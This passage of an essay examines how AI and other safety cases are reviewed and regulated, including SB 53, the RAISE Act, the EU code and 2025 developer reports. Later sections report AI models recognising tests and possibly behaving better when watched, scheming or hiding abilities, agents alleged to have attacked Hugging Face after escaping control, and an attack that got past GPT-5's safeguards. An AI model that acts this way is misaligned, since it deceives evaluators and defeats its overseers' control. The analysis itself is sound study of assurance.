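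Burr and Leslie respond to the related charge of ethics-washing, or making a bad project look ethical. They find it unsatisfying to reply that people can misuse any tool, and rely instead on scrutiny to expose the gaps in a case. The developer can then repair the case, or others can use the law to hold the developer to account. They also think the method prevents superficial work because it requires documented links between actions and justifications throughout a project.

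Documentation is poor protection, because a developer that intends to deceive will not follow the method in good faith. The Nimrod safety case was well documented, and Burr and Leslie themselves quote the inquiry's description of it as a "tick-box" exercise. Open criticism is much better protection, but it needs critics with access, time and some means of forcing a change. Without such critics, a developer can publish a weak case and still get credit for it. The answer therefore succeeds only for cases that outsiders examine.

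### Guidance from an ideal nobody reaches

Another worry is that an unreachable ideal can't guide anyone. Burr and colleagues report that critics dismiss goals such as fairness as "lofty, poorly defined, or unachievable", and they concede that the critics have a point about how much of an ideal people can achieve. Porter and colleagues set an especially high standard, under which a system fails if even one affected person could reasonably reject it. They also discuss Munn's criticism that AI principles are meaningless because their terms are abstract, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them.

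Porter and colleagues reply that they define their terms, that the template has a place for weighing one value against another, and that regulators increasingly draw on ethical frameworks. The point about regulators is reasonable, but it depends on regulators using the frameworks to decide what to approve. The point about definitions is only partly right, given the trouble over "undue".

A better reply is that an ideal can rank two options even if neither reaches it. Nobody can write a perfectly impartial case, but a draft that reports the untested groups is more impartial than one that omits them, and an author can tell the difference. Specifying an ideal can also make it achievable. The World Health Organization's definition of health equity counts only differences that people could avoid or remedy, so a hospital doesn't fail to meet it merely because some patients were born with weaker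 hearts.

The ideal gives much less help when its values conflict. A one-page leaflet is easier for patients to understand, but a ten-page one can include more of the evidence against the tool. Respect for the audience therefore favours the shorter leaflet and impartiality the longer one, and neither value includes a rule for weighing it against the other. The developer and a group of patients could agree on such a rule, for instance that the leaflet must include any detail that might change a patient's decision and may omit the rest. They would still argue about some details, but the leaflet would clearly have to mention a rare muscle disease on which nobody had tested the tool.

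## How assurance cases and assurance practice are judged

After the developer and the patients agree on what belongs in the leaflet, someone still has to judge whether the assurance case behind it is good. "Good" can mean that the document gives readers sound reasons to believe its claim, that writing it led people to find and deal with dangers, or that fewer patients are harmed.

A case can do well on one of these and badly on another. A consultant could write a clear case for the breathing-tube tool without visiting the ward, in which case the document would be good but the process nearly worthless. A team of nurses could write a muddled case but discover while writing it that colleagues skip the breathing trial, and get them to stop skipping it. A hospital with a bad document and a careless process could still go years without harming anyone because its doctors ignore the tool. A reviewer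 who has read only the document therefore can't vouch for the process or the outcomes.

### Tests for evidence borrowed from the courts

Burr and Leslie borrow three legal tests for judging the evidence in a document. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim. It is material if it could affect the decision, so nobody needs to prove a fact that both sides accept. It is admissible if no rule excludes it. Courts exclude hearsay, for example, even when it is relevant and material.

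Relevance and materiality transfer easily to assurance cases. For example, everyone agrees that the breathing-tube tool uses heart rate, so the author can leave out the proof. Lack of dispute is a better reason to cut material than the material's effect on the tool's reputation.

Admissibility is harder to transfer, because a court has published rules and a judge to apply them, and an assurance case has neither unless a regulator supplies them. Burr and Leslie's example is anecdotal evidence, which people accept in conversation but a court would not. Excluding anecdotes makes sense if a doctor reports that the tool was right about one difficult patient, which shows very little about its error rate. But if a nurse reports that staff skipped a breathing trial, a reviewer should check the report rather than exclude it. It is no more reliable than the doctor's, but one true exception is enough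 to refute the claim that every patient has a trial.

Burr and Leslie also want reviewers to judge evidence at three levels:

- how much a single item supports a particular claim;
- whether the items offered for that claim are enough to establish it;
- whether the whole case is enough to establish the top-level claim.

For example, the trial with no mistakes among 300 unready patients is enough to support a 1% limit on the error rate if the standard of proof is 95% confidence, but not if it is 99%. Even if every claim in the case is well supported, the case may fail because it has no claim about what staff do when the hospital's network goes down. Only someone who considers the case as a whole is likely to notice that gap.

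They add that whether something counts as evidence depends on its recipient's judgement. As with public justification, the recipient has to be informed and reasonable. Otherwise, a slogan could count as evidence just because a gullible reader accepted it.

### Review criteria and common fallacies

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the GSN standard's procedure for reviewing an argument as four steps of increasing difficulty. The reviewer first identifies the claims and the evidence linked to each, then checks for structural errors, such as circular arguments and unsupported claims. Third, the reviewer asks whether the argument is complete and clear enough to understand. In the fourth step, the reviewer judges whether the premises, taken together, are convincing enough to support the conclusion, and looks for defeaters.

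Many reviews never get as far as questioning the argument. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to dig the argument out of this material, which engineers call "industrial archaeology", may end up commenting on the presentation instead. Some practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* also distinguished questioning an argument from checking its spelling or notation. One gained most confidence from a big open discussion between the case's authors and several reviewers.

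A list of common mistakes can help with the difficult last step. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reduced five general lists of fallacies to 33 that are likely to occur in safety arguments and sorted them into eight groups.

| Group | How it might appear in a case for the breathing-tube tool |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Defining a "ready" patient as one the tool marks as ready |
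| Diversionary arguments | Twenty pages about the hospital's data centre |
| Fallacious appeals | "Forty other hospitals already use it" |
| Mathematical fallacies | Reporting one mistake in 60 patients as an error rate of 1.667% |
| Unsupported assertions | "Nobody has shown that it is unsafe" |
| Anecdotal arguments | "It was right about the three hardest patients on the ward" |
| Omission of key evidence | Ignoring nurses' reports of skipped breathing trials |
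| Linguistic fallacies | Using "ready" in two senses |

Real examples are often less obvious. One case that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. It included four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three were just statements that someone had specified various parts of the training, which is no reason to think the training works.

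Greenwell and colleagues left fallacies that involve deliberate deception out of their list, because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain any. They also left out wishful thinking, since authors are unlikely to write that a claim is true because they want it to be. The list therefore helps with honest mistakes in reasoning but gives little protection against an author who hides a bad result.

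### How far reviewers agree

Two of the authors independently read that European case, looking for fallacies. Reviewer A found 15 and reviewer B found 18, but only four were the same, so together they found 29. The overlap was small partly because the case repeated one bad inference, which A stopped marking after the first few times. But the reviewers also found 13 fallacies of other types, and none of those was found by both. With so little overlap, both reviewers probably missed many fallacies.

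The two reviewers agreed more about overall quality. Both found the case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay the most compelling of the three they read, although A found two fallacies in it and B found none. Three cases are too few to prove much, but a reviewer's overall verdict may be more reliable than their list of faults.

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) measured agreement more formally. Two safety experts gave AI-generated defeaters for a car's cruise control and for a system that protects the Large Hadron Collider separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues then calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares the experts' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than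 chance.

| What the experts marked | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The two experts gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%, on why the flaw mattered. Both gave most defeaters the top mark, so two people who handed out the same numbers of each mark at random would have agreed about 57% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. Kappa is a harsh measure when most marks are the same. Even so, in both systems the experts agreed most on where a flaw was and least on why it mattered, although whether a claim holds depends on why the flaw matters.

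A definite rubric helps assessors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one point of each other 96.7% of the time. Random scores would be within one point 62.5% of the time, so the second figure is far better than chance but less impressive than it looks. The assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a control but they had no evidence they could inspect that anyone enforced it. Developers could prevent many such disagreements by supplying the test log as well as a description of the test.

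Software could make the marks more uniform. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on defeaters the experts had agreed on, and it was more consistent with the individual experts. But those defeaters are presumably the easier ones, and a program can be consistently wrong. Yu and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review whole cases. The models did relatively well but sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or made comments too general to use, so Yu and colleagues still wanted human reviewers. Newer models may well do better. The reviews were scored for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a regulator would also need to know how many of the serious faults a model misses.

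Formulas for calculating confidence have so far been a poor replacement for judgement. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a case. According to Rushby (2017), they made small changes to the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Rushby argues that this happens because the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic of the argument.

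Since individual reviewers miss so much, a regulator should use several and have them work separately before they discuss their findings. What they find also depends on their expertise. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a project in which the parties reviewed each other's cases. The review of the system's development led to ten revisions, and the review of its operation led to only two. The operators found several faults in the developers' evidence, but the users could not identify any weakness in how the operators ran the service. Users have a right to be heard, but a developer can't treat their lack of objections as evidence that nothing is wrong.

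### Paper safety and probative blindness

A case can satisfy its reviewers and still be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think that cases for frontier AI could become paper safety if they don't reflect how the developer managed risk throughout development. They accept that the people writing these cases test their models rigorously and don't intend to rubber-stamp decisions.

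Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good answer when engineers begin the case alongside the design, but it doesn't help a developer that starts writing after the model is finished and the launch date is fixed.

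Rae and Alexander (2017) explain in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* how hard-working people can end up with false confidence. They call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Their definition requires that somebody carried out a specific activity, that people believed it would provide new information about safety, and that it didn't change what the organisation believed.

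The last condition is too broad, because a sound test of a safe battery also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. It is more useful to ask whether the activity would have changed anyone's mind if there had been a danger. Rae and Alexander suggest this themselves when they observe that regulators usually assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger.

For example, the company that made the Boeing 787's batteries scanned every one for debris and wrinkles, and rejected fewer than 1%. After batteries failed on two aircraft in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' resolution settings made such defects impossible to see. A clean scan was therefore just as likely for a bad battery as for a good one, so it was no evidence that a battery was good. Both failures happened within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. Boeing had estimated in its safety assessment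 that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. If that had been right, the chance of even one such failure in those 52,000 hours would have been at most about one in 190,000.

In 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether cement had sealed a well. Rising pressure in the pipe showed that it had not, but the crew explained the pressure away as a "bladder effect", tried a different test and interpreted the result as a pass. The well blew out and 11 people died.

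Recording a danger can also make people forget it, which Rae and Alexander call "retrograde probative amnesia". When the Australian government paid for home insulation in 2009, its staff held workshops to list the programme's risks. Early drafts of the plan included concerns about training and workplace safety, but the final risk register omitted both, and four installers later died.

These failures need different remedies. A manufacturer can check a scanner by scanning a battery with a known defect. Before a test, a drilling crew can write down which readings count as a failure and who may overrule such a reading. A project team can compare its final list of risks with the first draft and explain every missing item.

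Asking more experts may not solve the problem. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander point out that experts, panels and formal methods of combining opinions all increase people's confidence in a safety analysis, and ask whether the increase is justified.

Rae and Alexander studied four accidents whose outcomes they already knew. They chose them because false beliefs about safety had played a part. Their work shows that probative blindness happens and what it looks like. The work can't show how common this blindness is, because nobody has examined the same kinds of activity in organisations that had no accident.

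### Whether safety cases prevent harm

There is no good evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little serious research on whether the effort spent on a case would be better spent on other safety work. The main study they discuss, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), relies on published literature and interviews with practitioners, who may be right about the value of safety cases but are hardly neutral, since they write them for a living.

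One obstacle to testing whether safety cases reduce serious accidents is that such accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one per 1,000 plant-years, and safety cases would halve that rate. If researchers followed 50 plants with safety cases and 50 without for ten years, they should expect 0.25 accidents in the first group and 0.5 in the second, with a 47% chance of seeing none in either. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, they would need to follow the same 100 plants for about 900 years.

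Researchers could instead count near misses, which are much more frequent. But if writing a safety case makes staff more alert, they will report more near misses, and the method will seem to have failed even though it worked.

Practice also varies too much for a simple comparison. Engineers disagree about what belongs in a safety case, and a reactor's safety case has little in common with a hospital ward's. Companies rarely publish their cases or share data, and no manager will pay to put the same system through two complete assurance processes so that researchers can compare them. Other safety methods have the same problem, so the lack of evidence is no reason to prefer a rival method.

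Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how safety cases work before trying to measure how well they work. Researchers would develop competing explanations, including unflattering ones, and observe which fits what engineers do. For instance, safety cases may help mainly because writing the argument themselves gives engineers a better understanding of their system. If so, a developer that has an AI model write the case would save time but lose most of the benefit.

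### Safety cases in nine hospitals

The most detailed study of people writing safety cases for the first time comes from British hospitals. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a programme in which clinical teams at nine sites wrote safety cases for patient pathways, such as prescribing drugs on admission or recognising sepsis. The researchers conducted 143 interviews between 2012 and 2016 and analysed the 13 cases that the teams submitted, though one site never finished its case.

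The documents failed as assurance because none made an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, which the teams were meant to show. Some teams listed what they had done instead of describing how safe the pathway now was. The cases ranged from 14 to 360 pages, including appendices.

The process had better results. Teams found a median of 22 hazards each, and some were surprised by what went on in hospitals where they had worked for years. The teams fixed several communication and planning problems. One team reported 99 ways its pathway could fail and called for a radical redesign. A case that reveals such flaws is a success by the SCSC working group's standard.

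Teams couldn't fix problems such as staff shortages, and often the hospitals' leaders couldn't either. Some teams used the safety case to get their leaders' attention. The leaders had to choose between addressing a danger predicted on paper and addressing others that had already hurt patients. One leader worried about spending money on a "very squeaky" wheel that wasn't causing harm. Another pointed out that a hospital could write hundreds of safety cases that nobody would read.

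Liberati and colleagues could not establish whether patients became safer, partly because the data on processes and outcomes were poor. Some teams claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not support. The same charity funded both the programme and its evaluation, but this is not much of a worry because the findings are so critical of the programme.

This study is a poor basis for predicting how AI developers will do. The hospital teams were busy clinicians learning a new method, and no regulator was waiting for their documents. A large AI company can hire safety engineers and has much more control over its product. But it could easily face the same dilemma when a case reveals a hazard that is expensive to fix and hasn't yet hurt anyone. Without a regulator, the company's leaders will have to resolve it themselves.

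### Standards for assurers and auditors

Judging a case is difficult, so the people who do it need standards too. Burr and colleagues list several kinds of organisation that could supply them. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publish requirements. Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, check whether organisations that assess others are competent. Professional bodies, such as the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, represent individual practitioners. The *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, offers a more informal route, in which users publish cases, comment on one another's and gradually agree on what evidence a claim needs. Its developers admit that doing this well may take a lot of time.

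In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, meaning checks by firms independent of the developer. The government planned to form a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics for the people who do these checks, and then to set out the skills they need. Certification of individual professionals could follow.

A code of conduct could require assurers to disclose who pays them, refuse work they aren't competent to do, and report unwelcome findings. An honest assurer could cite it when a client asks for a more favourable report. But a voluntary code would do little to restrain dishonest assurers, who can decline to sign it. A doctor who breaks professional rules can lose the right to practise, and AI assurers would need a comparable penalty. The pollution auditors in Gujarat presumably knew that they shouldn't invent readings, and they became more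 honest after researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and checked.

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposed independent audits of frontier AI developers at four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors would have limited time and access, much as outside testers do now. At the highest, they would have enough access to satisfy governments that distrust each other and want to verify a treaty.

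These levels are useful because they grade how much an audit can establish, not how safe the company is. Auditors may find that a system is dangerous in a thorough audit, or find nothing wrong in a superficial one. A reader who sees that a company has "passed an audit" needs to know the level before drawing any conclusion. Companies may be tempted to advertise the level as a safety rating.

### When the score becomes the goal

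Scores make cases easier to compare, but they also give authors a target other than safety. Suppose a regulator scores cases on ten questions worth one point each. Developer A gets nine points, losing one because its test included no failed extubations. Developer B gets seven, losing three for poor layout, a missing glossary and an out-of-date diagram. A's case ranks higher, although it lacks the evidence that matters most. The regulator could avoid this by refusing approval to any case that fails an essential question, whatever its total score.

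The choice of what to count also changes what people produce. In the AI security framework, assessors gave ambiguous controls the lower score, so developers had a reason to supply something assessors could inspect. This rule improves security if developers supply an automatic check that blocks unsafe software, but it produces paper safety if they supply a file that merely has the right name. Similarly, a regulator that counted the defeaters in each case would get long lists of trivial ones.

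Burr and colleagues warn that organisations may treat risk assessment as a compliance exercise for an expert to complete, without involving the people at risk, and so miss hazards. A reviewer can make it harder to treat the assessment this way by asking questions that aren't on the form. In a hospital, for example, the reviewer could pick a claim at random, ask the engineer responsible what would prove it wrong, and then ask a nurse on the ward whether that has ever happened.

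Regulators could also test reviewers by planting ten serious faults in a sound case and sending it to them among their ordinary work. If a reviewer fills in every box on the form but finds only three of the faults, a completed form is weak evidence that a case has been reviewed well.

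## What AI developers publish and how far it meets the norms

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish several kinds of safety documents. A safety framework sets out what a company promises to do about catastrophic risks. A system card, or model card, describes a model and its test results at release. In a risk report, a company argues how large the risk from its systems is. Only risk reports come close to being assurance cases, but frameworks and system cards also contain safety claims, and laws in Europe and the United States now cover them.

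### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

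New York copied much of this wording in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register and that the attorney general has announced a team to enforce the law.

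The EU's AI Act is binding, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with it. Companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that the EU's AI Office gained full powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed many of the Act's other rules that year, but the National Law Review confirms that they left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

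The code's safety and security chapter calls for something much closer to an assurance case than the American laws do. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a model report that justifies why the risks are acceptable, describes the safety margins, and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In an assurance case, these conditions are called defeaters. The report must also include random samples of what the model did in each test, so the company can't show only flattering examples.

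| Norm | California and New York | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Developer chooses its own thresholds | Developer chooses its own criteria, but the AI Office can require it to reduce risks |
| Impartiality | Summaries of results; no explicit duty to present the case against | Conditions that would defeat the argument; random samples of test results |
| Consistency | Developer must follow its framework and publish reasons for major changes within 30 days | Developer must follow its framework and update the report if the justification weakens |
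| Respect for the audience | Public documents, with redactions explained | Full report goes to the AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |

The American laws enforce consistency more than any other norm. They require a developer to keep its promises but let it decide how much to promise, so a developer with a vague framework can comply easily. They protect legitimacy least. New York's legislature defined catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, but it left each developer to decide what probability of such an incident is acceptable. That choice gives the developer the conflict of interest that worried most of the experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues.

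Both states require a developer that redacts a public document to describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows. This covers most of what respect for the audience requires when a document is redacted, but the developer does not have to say whether the redacted material supports its claim or whether any outsider has seen it.

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Congress could still override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

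### The ban on misleading statements

Both states forbid developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban resembles Grice's maxim of quality but is broader because it includes the word "misleading", and a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out.

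SB 53 exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exemption while cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The exemption is fair to developers that make honest mistakes, but it could reward ignorance. Suppose a developer reports that its model misbehaved in 0.5% of tests, and omits that the model often remarked that it was being tested. The developer could hardly claim good faith if it had counted those remarks. If it had never looked for them, the exemption could still apply, unless a court decided that a reasonable developer would have looked.

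A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to the law, raises the opposite worry, that companies will avoid the ban by not talking about catastrophic risk. They can do this in interviews and blog posts, but not completely in the documents the law requires, because a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The law doesn't specify how long a summary has to be, though, so a cautious lawyer could reduce it to a few sentences.

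Enforcement is the greater weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law includes no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, is more favourable to the law but agrees that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. The report discloses that one of its authors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

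In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safety claims. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models in secure environments and monitored them robustly. The complaint calls these assurances misleading and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may not settle what SB 53's ban means.

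No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the most serious failure happened before release, the stage that public documents cover least. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made those risk assessments public, but the Assembly's analysis records that lawmakers removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential.

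### Three documents from 2025

Three documents from 2025 show how AI developers argue for their safety claims. Newer models have since surpassed the ones these documents cover, but readers can compare each document with an outside assessment.

Anthropic published its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025 as practice for the fuller reports it expected to write later. The report assesses the risk that one model, Claude Opus 4, would pursue its own aims in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it lacked the ability to carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. It did not think these two points were enough, so it also examined each of the main ways sabotage could happen separately. This is good practice because a reader can see which part of the argument covers which danger.

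*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out a safety case based on a model's inability to scheme, that is, to secretly pursue aims that its developer did not intend. The researchers wrote 16 tests of a model's ability to reason about its own situation and about how people oversee it. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Their warrant is that successful scheming requires these abilities and that the tests are easier than scheming in real use would be.

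The part of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* most like a safety case concerns biological weapons. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as if it could. It argued that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

| | Anthropic's risk report | DeepMind's safety case | OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low but not negligible | Models that fail the tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming | The safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of biological harm |
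| Main evidence | Tests of the model's goals and abilities; monitoring | Sixteen tests of abilities needed for scheming | Tests of biological knowledge; attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Outside assessment | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | An independent team, after publication | Several groups, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Withheld from the public | Some passages, which the reviewers saw | Little about the tests; outsiders can run them | The model's full reasoning, which METR could examine |
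| Counter-evidence | The limits of each argument; METR's published disagreements | Ways in which the tests could underestimate a model | An attack that got past every layer of the safeguards |

All three do badly on legitimacy. Anthropic calls the risk "very low" without giving a number or saying what level would be too high. OpenAI's thresholds come from its own framework, and its own staff judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. DeepMind's case doesn't state clearly which decision it supports, and this was one of the first things the independent team asked about. This omission matters less for DeepMind, because Phuong and colleagues were demonstrating a method rather than justifying a product release.

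Anthropic does best on impartiality. It released METR's review alongside its own report, so readers can see that METR agreed with its conclusion about the level of risk but disagreed with some of the reasoning. A simple pass would have hidden that disagreement. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting an attack that defeated all its safeguards while it was still working on a fix. However, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. A reviewer who needs the developer's permission to publish is not fully independent, and although nothing suggests that OpenAI suppressed a finding, readers can't rule it out.

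On consistency, OpenAI was right to require less evidence for treating the model as dangerous than for treating it as safe. Anthropic's report describes the models it had deployed by the summer, but Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the time it published the report, so a hurried reader could easily have thought the conclusion covered the newer model. DeepMind's reviewers had to ask what counted as the system and how long the conclusion would hold. Without those answers, someone could keep citing the case after the model or its use had changed.

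As for respect, outsiders can check DeepMind's case most easily because they can run the tests themselves. Anthropic's case is the easiest to contest because it presents a continuous argument, so readers can point to the step that seems wrong. OpenAI's card gives readers many results but mostly leaves them to work out how the results combine. None of the companies wrote a version for people with no technical background, although such people would be among the victims of a catastrophe.

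Anthropic's report is the best of the three overall, mainly because it states its warrants and comes with a critical review. It still falls well short on legitimacy, and better writing would not fix that.

### When a model recognises a test

The reasoning AI models produce sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like a test. This could undermine any safety argument based on good behaviour in tests, because a model might behave worse when it treats the situation as real.

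*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that o3's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% after it was trained to follow rules against covert behaviour. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and when the researchers varied this awareness, they found that more of it led to less covert behaviour. They could not rule out that awareness caused part of the drop. Feakins and colleagues mention the drop as an example of how a developer might argue that it has reduced a risk, but because of this possible effect, it is weaker evidence of safety in real use than the two percentages make it look.

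Anthropic openly reported the same problem in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research found that the model deceived less than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.1, but mentioned being tested in 58% of scenarios, up from 22%. Apollo warned that this awareness might account for some of the good behaviour.

A single overall rate can hide this. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and gets these results.

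| | Tests | Misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentions that it is being tested | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Model does not mention it | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| All tests | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |

A developer that publishes only the 2.3% is reporting an accurate figure, but if the model seldom suspects a test in ordinary use, 5% is probably a better estimate of how often it will misbehave in similar situations. Developers should therefore report the two rates separately and explain how they decided whether the model had noticed the test.

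The separate rates can still be misleading. The model may notice tests mainly when the scenario is far-fetched, and it may behave differently in far-fetched scenarios for other reasons. It may also notice a test without mentioning it, in which case even the 5% is too low. Training can make this worse: if a developer discourages the model from mentioning tests, the first row of the table will cover fewer cases even though the model notices just as many tests. Developers should disclose any training that could have had this effect.

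Experiments provide better evidence than counting a model's remarks about being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A developer can also make its tests more realistic or compare them with records of real use. A developer that has done none of these things should narrow its claim, for example to say that the model behaved well in tests that it often recognised.

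Test awareness raises a different problem for a safety case based on inability. If a model that can't scheme and a capable model that is hiding its abilities would both fail a test 95% of the time, a failure is no evidence of which model was tested. DeepMind's tests partly avoid this problem, because a model that doesn't understand its situation has no reason to hide anything. That defence becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests, and an author then needs separate evidence that the model was trying. The EU code requires developers to reduce the risk of models deceiving their evaluators, so a model report should explain how the developer did this.

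Later models could learn to recognise tests from published scenarios, so developers have a good reason not to publish every one. They can give outside reviewers the full transcripts and publish how often models recognise that they are being tested. They should measure this the same way for each new model, since otherwise a reader can't tell whether awareness is rising or the developer has changed how it counts.

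### Scores for the whole industry

Several groups have scored developers' documents and practices more systematically. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, but copying alone would still leave them without nearly half of the available score.

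The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, covers more than frameworks. For the winter 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C. The other five got a D or D−. No company got above a D on existential safety, the area that covers companies' plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

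*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 items they disclose, on matters such as training data, risks and how people use a model. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The researchers had changed many of the items and some of the companies, so the drop doesn't show that individual companies became that much more secretive.

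These scores measure different things. Stelling and colleagues score written promises, whereas the transparency index gives a point for disclosing a fact even if the fact is alarming. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but a score of 95 does not show that a model is safe. The *AI Safety Index* relies on experts' judgement to combine very different indicators, and other experts might have weighed them differently.

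The three projects' scores are more consistent for the industry as a whole than for any one company. All three projects found large gaps, and the low marks for risk tolerance fit the weakness on legitimacy in the three documents. But none of the projects mainly assesses whether the evidence for a particular model supports its developer's conclusion. Assessing that requires working through the argument step by step, as METR did with Anthropic's report.

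### Borrowing the authority of older industries

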